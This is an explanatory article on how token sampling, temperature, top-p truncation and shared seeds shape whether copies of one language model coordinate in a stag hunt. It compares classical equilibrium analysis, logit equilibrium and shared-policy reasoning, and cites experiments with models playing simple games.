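# Sampling randomness, temperature and shared seeds among copies of one language model

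## How a language model samples its choices, and the stag hunt

A large language model is a neural network that builds up its text from tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones, adding them one after another. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Weights are data, so an operator can load them onto many machines or run many conversations with them at once. Each of these runs is a copy, which shares no memory with the others and has no way to communicate with them. Two copies can answer the same question differently because most systems pick each token at random, according to probabilities that the network computes.

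Sampling randomness matters most when copies have to coordinate. Suppose two copies each make a choice, the payoff depends on both choices, and neither can send the other a message. Unlike two strangers, who would have little basis for predicting each other, the copies have identical weights and may both know it. But their choices also depend on random draws. Whether those draws make the copies separate players, or leave them one player in some useful sense, is partly a philosophical question. This section covers the technical side first because much of the disagreement depends on exactly where the randomness enters.

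### From logits to probabilities

At each step the network computes one raw score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is a positive number called the temperature, then

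p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, uses the example of a toy customer-service agent with four possible next tokens. The logits are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a clarifying question and −1.0 for denying the request. At T = 1, the probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. At T = 0.5, the probability of looking up the order rises to 0.869 and that of denying the request falls to nearly zero. At T = 2, they are 0.453 and 0.079. The logits stay the same in all three cases, but temperature changes how strongly the differences between them affect the probabilities.

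Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. In a choice between two actions, the gap between their logits determines both probabilities at a given temperature.

Take a model whose prompt describes a game and asks for a one-word answer, "stag" or "hare". Assume that each word is a single token and that no other token has any noticeable probability. If the logit for stag exceeds the logit for hare by a gap Δ, the softmax formula reduces to

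p = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ / T))

where p is the probability of stag. This p is the model's policy in the game: the probabilities with which it takes each action, given a particular prompt and particular settings. Let the gap be 2.94.

| Temperature | Δ / T | Odds of stag to hare | p | Hare answers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.88 | 358 to 1 | 0.997 | about 3 |
| 1 | 2.94 | 19 to 1 | 0.95 | about 50 |
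| 2 | 1.47 | 4.3 to 1 | 0.81 | about 187 |

Stag is the more likely answer at every temperature T. Raising T makes the model answer hare more often, and as T grows without limit, the probability p of answering stag falls towards one half.

Real models behave roughly like this. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, gave several models a two-action game and, in one condition, asked only for the letter of the chosen action, so that the answer was a single token. Each decision was made in a fresh conversation, so each reply came from a separate copy. The open-weight model Qwen3.8 27B, given one version of the prompt at T = 1, chose one letter in 45 percent of 40 replies and the other letter in the rest. Higher temperatures moved the choice frequencies towards one half, as the formula predicts.

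The formula applies less neatly when a model reasons in writing before it answers, because the answer then depends on many tokens, each with its own draw. The probability of stag becomes a sum over every piece of reasoning the model might write, where each term is the probability of that reasoning times the probability of stag given that reasoning. This sum doesn't depend on a single logit gap, so nobody can read the effect of temperature off one equation. Two copies may well choose the same action, but they will usually reason in different words. Aboulalaâ considers a text whose most likely word has probability 0.45 at every step. The most likely sequence of seven words then has probability 0.45⁷, about 0.0037, or roughly one draw in 270.

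### Greedy decoding and truncation

A system can also avoid randomness by using greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. This is called temperature zero because the softmax probability of the top token approaches 1 as T approaches 0. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software handles that case separately. Under greedy decoding, the example model answers "stag" every time. So would a model with a logit gap of only 0.01, which would answer "stag" with probability 0.5025 at T = 1. Greedy decoding therefore hides how close the probabilities of the two answers were.

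Top-p truncation, or nucleus sampling, lies between the two. The software sorts the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least some threshold, discards the others and rescales what remains. According to Aboulalaâ, the threshold is usually between 0.9 and 0.95, and software usually applies temperature before truncation. Truncation is meant to stop a model from picking one of the thousands of very unlikely tokens that would derail a text, but in a two-action game it can remove one of the actions entirely. With a threshold of 0.9 and T = 1, stag alone has a probability of 0.95, so the software discards hare and the model always chooses stag. At T = 2, stag has a probability of only 0.81, so hare stays in and the model chooses it almost one time in five.

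Small differences in the gap can determine whether hare can be sampled at all. Moonshot AI fixes top-p at 0.95 for its model kimi-k2.6 and does not let customers change it. At T = 1, a gap of 2.94 gives stag a probability of 0.9498, just below the threshold, so hare could still be sampled. A gap of 2.95 would eliminate it.

### The draw and the seed

Given the same input and the same numerical conditions, the network would produce the same list of probabilities again. Randomness enters only in the next step, which Aboulalaâ pictures as throwing a dart at a line of length one. The line is divided into pieces, one for each token, each as long as that token's probability, and the token whose piece the dart hits comes next.

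In the example at T = 1, a copy hunts stag if its random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.95, and hunts hare otherwise. If one copy draws 0.40 and another draws 0.97, the first hunts stag and the second hunts hare, even though their policies are identical and both carried them out correctly. The random number contains no information about the game, the prompt or the other copy. What the model has learned affects the choice only through the probabilities, which here are 0.95 for stag and 0.05 for hare.

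Computers usually throw the dart with a pseudorandom generator rather than physical randomness. This algorithm produces a sequence of numbers that looks random statistically but is fully determined by its seed, the number that sets its starting point. Two runs of the generator with the same seed give the same numbers in the same order. If two copies of the model have equal probabilities and equal seeds, and have used the same number of draws, their darts land in the same place. Both hunt stag if the dart lands at 0.40, and both hunt hare if it lands at 0.97.

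The copies must also turn random numbers into tokens in the same way. Instead of the dart, many systems use the Gumbel-max trick: they divide each logit by T, add a separate random number to each result, and take the token with the largest total. Aboulalaâ proves that this gives exactly the softmax probabilities if the added numbers follow the Gumbel distribution. Two copies that used different methods would have the same p but could still choose different tokens from the same seed.

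### What two copies have in common

Two copies of a model always share their weights, but their prompts may differ, and that can greatly change what they choose. In the game that Foster used, at one setting of the prizes, Gemma 4 31B chose a given action in all of its one-letter replies when the prompt listed that action first, and in none when the prompt listed it second. Copies given the same rules with the actions in a different order can therefore have opposite policies. Two copies are sure to have the same policy only when their prompts and sampling settings also match.

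Two runs of the same model do not automatically draw the same random numbers. Ordinarily each run has its own generator in its own state, so the draws are independent, which is called independent sampling. Sharing random numbers takes a deliberate step. According to Hydari and Iqbal, full agreement requires the same weights, tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), decoding code and context, a network computation that gives equal results for equal inputs, and synchronized generators. Under these conditions, the two copies compute the same probabilities for the first token and draw the same random number, so they pick the same token. Their contexts then remain equal, and the same reasoning applies to every later token. Hydari and Iqbal's tutorial includes code that loads the small model GPT-2 twice and gives each instance its own generator with the same seed, so both write the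 same continuation while sampling at a temperature of 0.8.

Commercial services meet these conditions only in part. Thinking Machines report in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that even temperature zero does not make them deterministic in practice. Services also differ in how much of the sampling process customers can control. OpenAI describes a seed setting in its *Advanced usage* guide that should make outputs "(mostly) deterministic". A user on its forum writes in the thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that OpenAI has since deprecated the setting, but this is not an official statement. Cohere tells customers on its *predictable outputs* page that consecutive requests with the same seed will generate the same tokens, but warns that model updates may invalidate a seed.

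By contrast, Anthropic's models released after Claude Opus 4.6 accept only a temperature of 1.0 and reject any top-p below 0.99, according to the *Class* page in the reference for the company's programming library. The page lists no seed setting. Two copies of a recent Claude model running through this interface therefore normally sample independently at T = 1, and a user cannot make them act alike by lowering the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list a similar restriction among the changes that can break older code on Claude Haiku 5.5, a model for high-volume work.

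### The stag hunt

Game theorists have a standard example for the problem of coordinating without a guarantee, which goes back to a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters decide separately whether to hunt a stag or a hare. Catching the stag takes both of them. Either can catch a hare alone, but a hare is worth less. With the payoffs used throughout, each cell giving the first hunter's payoff and then the second's:

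| | Second hunts stag | Second hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **First hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Hare pays 3 whatever the other hunter does. Stag pays 4 if the other also hunts stag, and nothing otherwise.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing their own choice alone. The stag hunt has two equilibria in which nobody randomises. If both hunt stag, a hunter who switches to hare lowers their payoff from 4 to 3. If both hunt hare, a hunter who switches to stag lowers their payoff from 3 to 0. A third equilibrium, in which both hunters randomise, is relevant to the view that copies are separate players. The outcomes in which the hunters choose differently are not equilibria, since either hunter would gain by switching to the other's choice.

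John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two ways of ranking equilibria, which give different results in this game. Both hunting stag is payoff dominant, meaning that every player does better there than in the other equilibrium. Both hunting hare is risk dominant, which roughly means that it is the safer choice for a player who is unsure what the other will do. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk dominant choice is the one with the higher average payoff when the other player is equally likely to do either. Here hare yields 3 and stag yields 2. If a hunter believes the other will choose stag with probability q, stag yields 4q on average, which exceeds 3 only when q is above three quarters.

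The stag hunt suits the study of copies because a hunter who is sure the other will hunt stag wants to hunt stag too, so the only obstacle to cooperation is doubt about what the other will do. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting even against a partner who is certain to cooperate. Two human hunters may doubt each other's character, reasoning and nerve. Two copies with the same weights, prompt and settings have the same policy, which removes most of this doubt. The remaining doubt is about which action each copy will sample from that policy.

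At T = 1, the example model and its copy each hunt stag with probability 0.95. If they sample independently, sometimes one will hunt stag while the other hunts hare, and the one that hunted stag will get nothing. But the same weights and prompt give both copies the same probabilities, and with a shared seed they would also choose the same action. The disagreement over how such copies should reason starts with whether they make one choice or two in this game.

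## The view that sampled copies are separate players

A classical game theorist would say that the copies make two choices, because each draws its own random number. Identical weights let each copy work out how its partner tends to play, much as a chess player might by studying an opponent's past games. But the partner's actual move depends on a random draw that is independent of the other copy's draw.

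Under independent sampling, the probability that both copies hunt stag is p × p, so the probability that one copy hunts stag given that the other did is p² / p = p. If the other copy hunted hare, the probability is (1 − p)p / (1 − p), which is also p. A copy of the example model at T = 1 should therefore still expect its partner to hunt stag 95 percent of the time, whether it finds itself hunting stag or hare.

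The argument holds only if the copy knows p. Suppose a copy cannot tell whether the model's policy is p = 0.95 or p = 0.05, and thinks the two equally likely. Before it chooses, it therefore gives its partner an even chance of hunting stag. If it then hunts stag, it should put 95 percent on the higher value, and its estimate that the partner will hunt stag rises to about 0.905. A classical game theorist can accept this, because the copy has learned about the policy the two share, and would have learned just as much by watching a third copy choose. Once it knows the policy, it learns nothing more about its partner from its own draw.

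The classical advice is then to treat the other copy as a player who hunts stag with probability p, and to compare the expected payoffs. If p = 0.95, the expected payoff is 4 × 0.95 = 3.80 for stag and 3 for hare, so stag is the better choice. This calculation holds the partner's policy fixed and ignores any way the two policies might change together. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) appeal to the same independence in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* when they choose Nash equilibrium as the baseline for scoring copies that cannot communicate.

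### How often two copies agree

Two copies agree if both hunt stag, which has probability p², or if both hunt hare, which has probability (1 − p)². The agreement rate is the sum:

agreement rate = p² + (1 − p)²

With two actions, the probability that two copies with the same p agree is never below one half, and it reaches 1 only if p is 0 or 1. Foster uses the same formula for two users who each delegate a decision to the same model. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives a version for any number of actions, which multiplies the two copies' probabilities for each action and adds the products. This version also covers copies with different prompts. If the order of the options gives one copy p = 0.95 and the other p = 0.05, the two agree only 9.5 percent of the time, although their weights are identical.

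Full cooperation becomes less likely as the number of copies grows. The chance that N independent copies all hunt stag is p^N, because each must draw stag separately. The table applies these formulas to the example model, whose logit gap is 2.94. The last column gives the average payoff per copy in a pair, 4p² + 3(1 − p).

| Temperature | p | Both of two copies hunt stag | Agreement rate | All of ten copies hunt stag | Average payoff in a pair |
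|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.97 | 3.99 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.60 | 3.76 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 3.21 |

For a pair, the loss at T = 1 is modest. In about 95 of a thousand games, one copy would catch nothing while the other takes a hare. For ten copies the loss is severe, because the hunt fails if even one copy samples hare.

Group size also affects which choice is better on the classical view. Suppose that the stag needs all N hunters and still gives each of them 4, while a hare still gives 3. Stag is then better only if p^(N−1), the probability that the other N − 1 copies all hunt stag, exceeds 0.75. At T = 1 this holds for groups of up to six. In a group of seven, stag yields about 2.94 on average, so hare is better. At T = 0.5 the limit is 104 copies, and at T = 2 it is two. Sampling noise alone can therefore make hare the sensible choice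 even when every member favours stag by 19 to 1 and has no reason to doubt the others' judgement.

The same arithmetic appears in economists' weakest-link game, in which everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort anyone makes. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, write the gain from high effort as Vp^(N−1) − C, where V is the value of a unit of effort and C its cost. With V = 4 and C = 3, this is the stag hunt. They report that people in laboratory experiments also find it harder to coordinate on high effort as groups grow.

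### The mixed equilibrium and its poor payoff

If the copies are two players, the natural next step is to look for equilibria. Let one copy hunt stag with probability r while its partner hunts stag with probability p. Its average payoff is

r × 4p + (1 − r) × 3 = 3 + r(4p − 3)

The bracket is zero at p = 0.75, the break-even belief found earlier. A copy is indifferent between its two actions only at this value, so only then can randomising be a best response. The game therefore has a third equilibrium besides the two in which neither copy randomises. In this symmetric mixed equilibrium, both copies hunt stag with probability p* = 0.75.

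The example model's strategy of hunting stag 95 percent of the time is not an equilibrium. A copy that always hunted stag would earn 3.80 instead of 3.76 against a partner that still did so 95 percent of the time. In the classical view, the randomness in the model's choice is a small mistake.

In the mixed equilibrium, each copy hunts stag with probability p = 0.75 and earns 3 on average, the same as it would get by hunting hare every time with no risk. Two independent copies both hunt stag 56.25 percent of the time, both hunt hare 6.25 percent of the time, and mismatch in the remaining 37.5 percent. The averages must match because a player who is indifferent between stag and hare expects to earn the same from both, and hare always earns 3. Policies with p between 0 and 0.75 do worse. For example, two copies that each flip a fair coin earn 2.5 each on average.

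The mixed equilibrium also responds to incentives in an odd way. If the stag were worth 6 to each hunter instead of 4, the indifference condition would become 6p = 3, and p* would fall to one half. The hunters would hunt stag less often when it was worth more, because p* must make the other player indifferent. Goeree and colleagues point out the same oddity in the weakest-link game, where a lower effort cost reduces the probability of high effort in the middle equilibrium.

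Sampled copies randomise, but there is no reason to expect them to hunt stag with the mixed-equilibrium probability p* = 0.75. The network computes the logit gap from the prompt and the operator sets the temperature, and neither step involves solving for an equilibrium. The example model's gap is 2.94, and a probability of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1, which requires 2.94 / T = ln 3, or T ≈ 2.68. Below that temperature it hunts stag more often than the equilibrium prescribes, and above it less often. A model with a gap of 1.10 would reach 0.75 at T = 1, and one with a gap of 6 would need T ≈ 5.5.

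Foster's experiments support this in a game where the case for randomising is much stronger. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, so a predictable player loses to an opponent who notices. In one version, the player who wants to differ must choose a particular action 12.5 percent of the time in equilibrium. Gemma 4 31B, answering with a single letter, chose it in 28.1 percent of replies at T = 0.25 and 31.7 percent at T = 1.5. Raising the temperature moved the model further from equilibrium because higher temperatures pull the probability of each choice towards one half, wherever the equilibrium is.

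Telling a model the right probability doesn't help either. In a separate task with no opponent, Foster asked six models to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise. When the stated probability was three quarters, the same as p* in the stag hunt, and the models reasoned before answering, all six chose the more likely letter every time, across 1,800 replies in total. Token sampling was on throughout, but the choice was almost fully determined by the time the models answered. When the same models could request a random number from an outside tool, they chose the more likely letter 68 to 76 percent of the time, close to the stated probability. So a copy could play the mixed equilibrium by using an outside source of randomness, but not by relying on its own sampling.

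### Logit equilibrium

The equilibria above assume that players never make mistakes. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) relaxes that assumption in a way that looks formally much like sampling from a language model. Players choose better actions more often but don't always choose the best one, and each player expects the others to behave in the same way. In equilibrium, the probabilities that players expect match the probabilities of their noisy responses to those expectations.

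In the most common version, logit equilibrium, the response is a softmax over expected payoffs. Goeree and colleagues explain that the softmax arises because a player adds a random disturbance to each action's expected payoff and takes the action with the highest total. This is the Gumbel-max trick with payoffs in place of logits.

In the stag hunt, stag beats hare by 4p − 3 on average against a partner who hunts stag with probability p. The logit equilibria are therefore the solutions of

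p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(4p − 3) / τ))

where τ sets the amount of noise. Economists usually write the formula with λ = 1/τ, which they call precision. The unknown p appears on both sides, as the player's own probability on the left and as the partner's on the right, so the equation has to be solved numerically.

At τ = 0.2 the equation has three solutions for the probability of hunting stag. One is almost zero, so both copies nearly always hunt hare, and the others are about 0.83 and 0.99. The middle solution is unstable. If each copy expects the other to hunt stag with probability 0.85, its noisy response is to hunt stag with probability about 0.88. Responding to 0.88 gives 0.93, then 0.97, and the sequence settles near 0.99. Starting from 0.80 instead gives 0.73, then 0.41, then about 0.001. Goeree and colleagues use the same reasoning for the weakest-link game, where starting beliefs above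 the middle point lead to high effort and those below it lead to low effort.

As τ rises, the two upper solutions move towards each other until they meet and vanish at a τ of about 0.28, which eliminates the good equilibrium. Beyond that, only the low solution is left, and its value at τ = 2 is about 0.28. A copy that expects its partner to make frequent mistakes has good reason to avoid the stag, and its partner can expect it to do so.

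This provides a way to select between the stag and hare equilibria. McKelvey and Palfrey start with unlimited noise, where every action is equally likely, and trace how the equilibrium changes as the noise gradually falls. For almost every game, the path ends at a single Nash equilibrium. In the stag hunt, the probability of hunting stag starts at one half, falls to 0.28 at τ = 2 and 0.06 at τ = 1, and the path ends with both players hunting hare. Zhang (2012), in *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection*, shows that in symmetric coordination games with two actions, the path always ends at the risk-dominant equilibrium.

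The result does not hold for all such games. *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games* (Zhang and Hofbauer, 2016) shows that the path can end elsewhere when the two players have different payoffs. Two copies in the same position have the same payoffs, so this exception doesn't move the end of their path to the stag equilibrium. Zhang also proves that adding one suitable option, which a rational player would never take, can send the path to a different equilibrium.

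### Does sampling temperature play the part of τ?

In the example model, a copy sampled at temperature T behaves very differently from a logit player with τ = T, although equating them is the obvious reading of the two softmax formulas.

| Value of T or τ | Example model's p at sampling temperature T | Logit equilibria at noise level τ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | above 0.999 | almost 0, 0.83 and 0.99 |
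| 1 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.28 |

Lowering T makes the example model more certain to hunt stag, whereas reducing noise along McKelvey and Palfrey's path makes the players more certain to hunt hare. The results differ because the numerator in the sampling formula is a fixed gap of 2.94, while the numerator in the logit equilibrium is 4p − 3, which shrinks and then turns negative as the partner becomes less reliable. The two would coincide only if the model's logits tracked expected payoffs, with a gap between stag and hare proportional to 4p − 3 for the p that actually results.

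The software applies the temperature after the network has computed the logits, so unless the prompt mentions the temperature, the network has no information about how noisy its partner's sampling will be.

The τ that would make the example model's behaviour a logit equilibrium is 4p − 3 divided by the logarithm of the odds, which is about 0.17 at T = 0.5, 0.27 at T = 1 and 0.17 at T = 2. An analyst who saw only the choices at T = 1 and T = 2 would conclude that the model was a more precise player at T = 2, even though the operator had doubled its temperature. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) fitted λ to the choices of several models at a nominal T = 1, and they warn that choices alone cannot separate a model's preferences from the way its provider samples; separating them would require the logits.

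The evidence on how closely real logits track payoffs is mixed. *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026) describes a test in which a language model had to infer, from the colour of a drawn ball, which of two boxes it came from. The model's choices followed a logit curve in the correct probability, and they became more random as the temperature rose from 0 to 0.5 to 1. The simple reading predicts this pattern, but the task has no other player, so the model did not have to allow for a partner's mistakes.

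The fit seems worse in games. Because λ multiplies payoffs, a logit player with a fixed τ should favor the better-paying action much more strongly if every prize grows tenfold, as if τ had fallen to a tenth of its value. Foster twice multiplied the prizes in matching pennies by ten, and neither increase moved any model's average choice share by more than 4.4 percentage points. Models might judge prizes relative to one another, in which case their scale would not matter. But Foster's models also responded strongly to action labels, which don't affect payoffs. Answering immediately, Qwen3.8 27B chose an action 29 points less often when it was labeled J than when it was labeled F, and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning chose an action 48 points more often when it was labeled Z than when it was labeled W. This suggests that the gap between actions' logits depends on more than expected payoff.

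Pechon-Elkins and Chun tested logit responses on a bluffing game in which each player holds a private number, claims a number at least as high, and may be challenged. For every model with usable data, a constant bluffing rate predicted new decisions at least as well as the fitted logit model. Their payoff formula differed from the rules the models played under, which may partly explain why the logit model did no better, so the result is only weak evidence against the idea that logits follow payoffs.

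τ and T would coincide in one setting. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which relates game theory to reinforcement learning, describes agents that learn the value of each action by playing one another and choose by softmax over those values at a fixed temperature. If learning converges, the learned values match the payoffs that the agents' choices produce, and the result is a logit equilibrium. This is equivalent to a Nash equilibrium of an altered game in which players earn a bonus for being unpredictable. Copies trained on the stag hunt in this way would have logits that allow for each other's noise, and at T = 1 with these payoffs they would nearly always hunt hare. A model that learned mostly from text and first meets the stag hunt in a prompt has had no such training to align its logits with the payoffs.

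### When the model reasons before it answers

So far, p has come from one gap between two logits. When a model reasons first, p is instead the sum over everything it might write:

p(T) = Σᵣ P_T(r) × P_T(stag | r)

Here r is a piece of reasoning, and the subscript T shows that temperature affects both the reasoning and the answer that follows it. The classical argument still applies because two copies that sample separately write their reasoning independently. Their agreement rate is still p² + (1 − p)², with this overall p, but p now depends on temperature in a different way.

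As T rises, p, the probability that the model chooses stag, can fall and then rise again. Suppose that the model's opening sentence settles its answer, and that it has ten possible openings. In one, with a logit of 2, the model notes that both hunters do best with the stag, and it chooses stag. In three others, each with a logit of 1.5, it focuses on the risk and chooses hare. The remaining six are eccentric, each with a logit of −1, and also lead to stag. At T = 0.1 the model almost always samples the first opening, and p is 0.98. At T = 1 the three cautious openings are together more likely than the first, and p falls to 0.42. At T = 4 the eccentric openings are common enough to raise p to 0.59. If the model chose between only two answers without reasoning, raising T would always bring p closer to one half.

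Length can also make p change abruptly with temperature. Suppose an argument for stag runs to 200 tokens, and at each token the word that continues the argument has a logit 7.6 higher than one that derails it. The chance of getting through all 200 tokens is about 0.90 at T = 1, 0.28 at T = 1.5 and 0.01 at T = 2. If a derailed argument tends to end in hare, p drops from high to low over this range. The probability of a one-word answer with the same gap would only fall from 0.9995 to 0.98.

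Foster read 20 transcripts in which Claude Haiku 5.5 took the part of the player who wants to differ. In all of them, the model worked out the equilibrium probabilities correctly and then argued for a single action. Some copies chose the action with the larger equilibrium probability and gave that as their reason. The rest broke the tie by considering what the two players would earn together, and chose the other action. The copies split between the two actions because they had settled on different arguments, each of which led firmly to one action.

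More often, in these experiments, the arguments led to the same conclusion. As the player who wants to match, Qwen3.8 27B chose the action with the enlarged prize in 65 percent of its immediate answers when that prize was at its largest, and in 99 percent of its answers after reasoning. The weights and the temperature were the same in both conditions. For 65 of 72 versions of the prompt, Gemma 4 31B gave the same answer in all 40 replies. In one reply, it wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, and continued, "But since I have to pick one". Sampling at T = 1 varied the wording but rarely changed the decision.

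There is less evidence on how temperature itself affects models that reason. Foster varied it only for immediate answers. Ballestero and colleagues asked models to name a city, a colour and so on, in some cases with a reward for matching another copy and an instruction to think thoroughly. They found that higher temperatures lowered agreement, which is the usual effect in tasks with many possible answers. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had Claude Haiku 4.5 play their bluffing game against itself at temperatures of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1. When it held a low number, it bluffed 57, 65, 50 and 55 percent of the time, respectively. They attributed the variation to noise, which is reasonable with ten games at each temperature, but so small a test could not have detected a real reversal either. Finding p for a reasoning model at a given temperature requires running the prompt many times at that temperature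 and counting the answers.

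## The view that copies share one policy

Classical game theory calculates what a copy would gain by changing its p while its partner's p stays fixed. But two copies with the same weights, prompt and settings always have the same p, so one cannot have p = 0.95 while the other has p = 0.75. Their draws can still differ, with one copy drawing stag and the other hare. A copy considering what would happen if its own p were higher should therefore suppose that its partner's p is higher too.

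On this view, we should evaluate the policy, judging it by how well two copies do when both follow it. The copies are like two employees whose manager gives them the same written rule, such as "roll a die and hunt hare on a six". The employees will sometimes act differently, but rewriting the rule changes what both of them do.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, applies similar reasoning to a different problem. It asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, and describes its decisions as "more like policies than individual choices". The concern is that some of those users may mean harm, and the copies don't have to coordinate with each other. But here too, one set of weights produces every answer, so a tendency to answer in a certain way affects many conversations at once.

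### The payoff of a shared policy

Suppose both copies hunt stag with probability p and draw independently. Each copy's average payoff, given earlier for particular temperatures, then becomes a function of the policy:

V(p) = 4p² + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 3p + 4p²

V is highest at p = 1, where it equals 4. The table lists V with two rates at which a copy's payoff changes. If one copy raises its p slightly while its partner's p stays fixed, that copy's payoff changes at the rate 4p − 3. If both raise p together, each copy's payoff changes at the rate 8p − 3, the slope of V.

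| p | V(p) | Rate of gain if one copy raises p | Rate of gain if both raise p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| 0.375 | 2.44 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 3.76 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The two rates differ by 4p, the rate at which a copy gains as its partner hunts stag more often. At the mixed equilibrium, p* = 0.75, a copy that moves alone to 0.80 still earns 3, but if both copies move to 0.80, each earns 3.16. Between 0.375 and 0.75 the two rates have opposite signs, so a copy does better by hunting stag less often if it moves alone, but more often if both copies move together.

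Noise can still do harm when copies share a policy. Always choosing hare gives a payoff of 3, and V(p) − 3 equals p(4p − 3), so a noisy stag policy does better only when p exceeds 0.75. A classical player uses the same threshold when deciding whether to trust a partner. In the example model, p exceeds 0.75 only when T is below about 2.68.

The comparison changes if the copies can choose only which action to lean towards, and the temperature makes them stray equally often either way. Leaning towards stag then beats leaning towards hare by V(p) − V(1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive whenever p is above one half. At T = 4, the model's lean towards stag is worth 2.80, an equally strong lean towards hare is worth 2.45, and a guaranteed hare is worth 3. So at high temperatures the best choice depends on whether the copies can make their choice certain.

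Developers and operators can use V(p) without taking a philosophical position, because they set the weights, prompt and temperature for every copy. A classical game theorist would also tell them to maximise V. The disagreement is about whether a copy in the middle of a run should reason as if it were setting p for both copies.

### Degrees of similarity

Philosophers have two main theories of how to choose in such a case. Evidential decision theory counts everything a choice would indicate about the world, including what a similar agent is likely to do. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice would cause. A copy's choice does not cause its partner's choice, so a causal theorist ignores the correlation between them.

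*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) defines an equilibrium that covers the range between these positions. Its parameter b, between 0 and 1, is the probability that a player's partner makes the same change of strategy the player is considering. At b = 0, it reduces to Nash equilibrium. At b = 1, which is meant for exact copies, the players must use whichever shared strategy gives them the highest payoff. Because b applies to strategies, two copies with b = 1 can still draw different actions.

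In the stag hunt, if both copies currently hunt stag with probability p and one considers switching to r, it expects

3 + r(4[br + (1 − b)p] − 3)

At p = 0.75, switching to always hunting stag gives 3 + b, so the mixed equilibrium disappears as soon as b is above zero. Both hunting hare remains an equilibrium for longer, because switching from there to always hunting stag gives 4b, which exceeds 3 only when b is above 0.75. Above that value, both hunting stag is the only equilibrium, even if the copies are not certain that they will change together.

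Kundu and colleagues also tested how language models use information about similarity. An early version of their prompt told a model that it was some percentage similar to its opponent. Some models interpreted this as the chance that the two answers were correlated, and others as the chance that both players sampled from the same distribution. Stag yields 4 if the partner's action matches the copy's own, but 4p on average if only the probabilities match, which is 3.25 for the example model at T = 2. A copy that infers "we will take the same action" from "we have the same weights" therefore overestimates stag's payoff by 0.75 at that temperature.

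The final prompt described similarity as how alike the two players' reasoning was when they faced the same problem. Most of the tests used the prisoner's dilemma, with ten samples per condition. Six of nine models went from always defecting at 0 percent similarity to always cooperating at 100 percent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, and its reasoning tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at 80 percent similarity but fell back to zero at higher scores. In the stag hunt, the similarity score mattered mostly when it was low. Because the models were given a score instead of playing actual copies of themselves, the tests measure how they reason about similarity and don't establish whether that reasoning is sound.

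Kundu and colleagues do not claim to settle whether an ideal agent should reason this way. They note that a causal decision theorist who sees similarity as only a correlation would defect in the prisoner's dilemma at any score. In the stag hunt, though, a causal decision theorist would hunt stag if the partner were reliable enough.

### When a good shared policy is also an equilibrium

In a common-payoff game, every player receives the same payoff in every outcome. If copies share a policy in such a game, and no small change that all of them make together would raise the payoff, then no copy can raise it by changing alone, even by a large change. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) prove this in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*.

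The proof is by contradiction. Suppose one player could gain by switching to some action, and let all the players shift a tiny probability, ε, towards that action. With two players and ε = 0.01, the shift changes exactly one player's action at most about 2 percent of the time, and both players' actions about 0.01 percent of the time. Changing only one player's action improves the payoff by assumption. As ε shrinks, single changes become so much more common than double changes that their gain outweighs any harm from the double changes. The small joint shift would therefore raise the payoff, which contradicts the starting point.

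Two versions of a game with self-driving taxis show that the converse fails. One group of passengers wants to go home and another wants to go to work. Each of two taxis picks one group, choosing the group going home with probability q.

- If one taxi is enough for each group, the taxis should split up. The payoff is 2 if they pick different groups and 1 if they pick the same one, so a shared q yields 1 + 2q(1 − q). This is highest at q = 0.5, where it is 1.5.
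- If the groups are large and each needs both taxis, the payoff is 1 if the taxis pick the same group and 0 otherwise. A shared q yields q² + (1 − q)², which is also the agreement rate. This is lowest at q = 0.5, where it is 0.5.

In both versions, tossing fair coins is a Nash equilibrium, because a taxi whose partner tosses a coin gets the same average payoff whatever it does. Among shared policies, the 50–50 policy is a local maximum when the taxis should split up and a local minimum when they are needed in the same place. Checking that neither taxi gains by changing its policy alone therefore does not distinguish the best shared policy from the worst.

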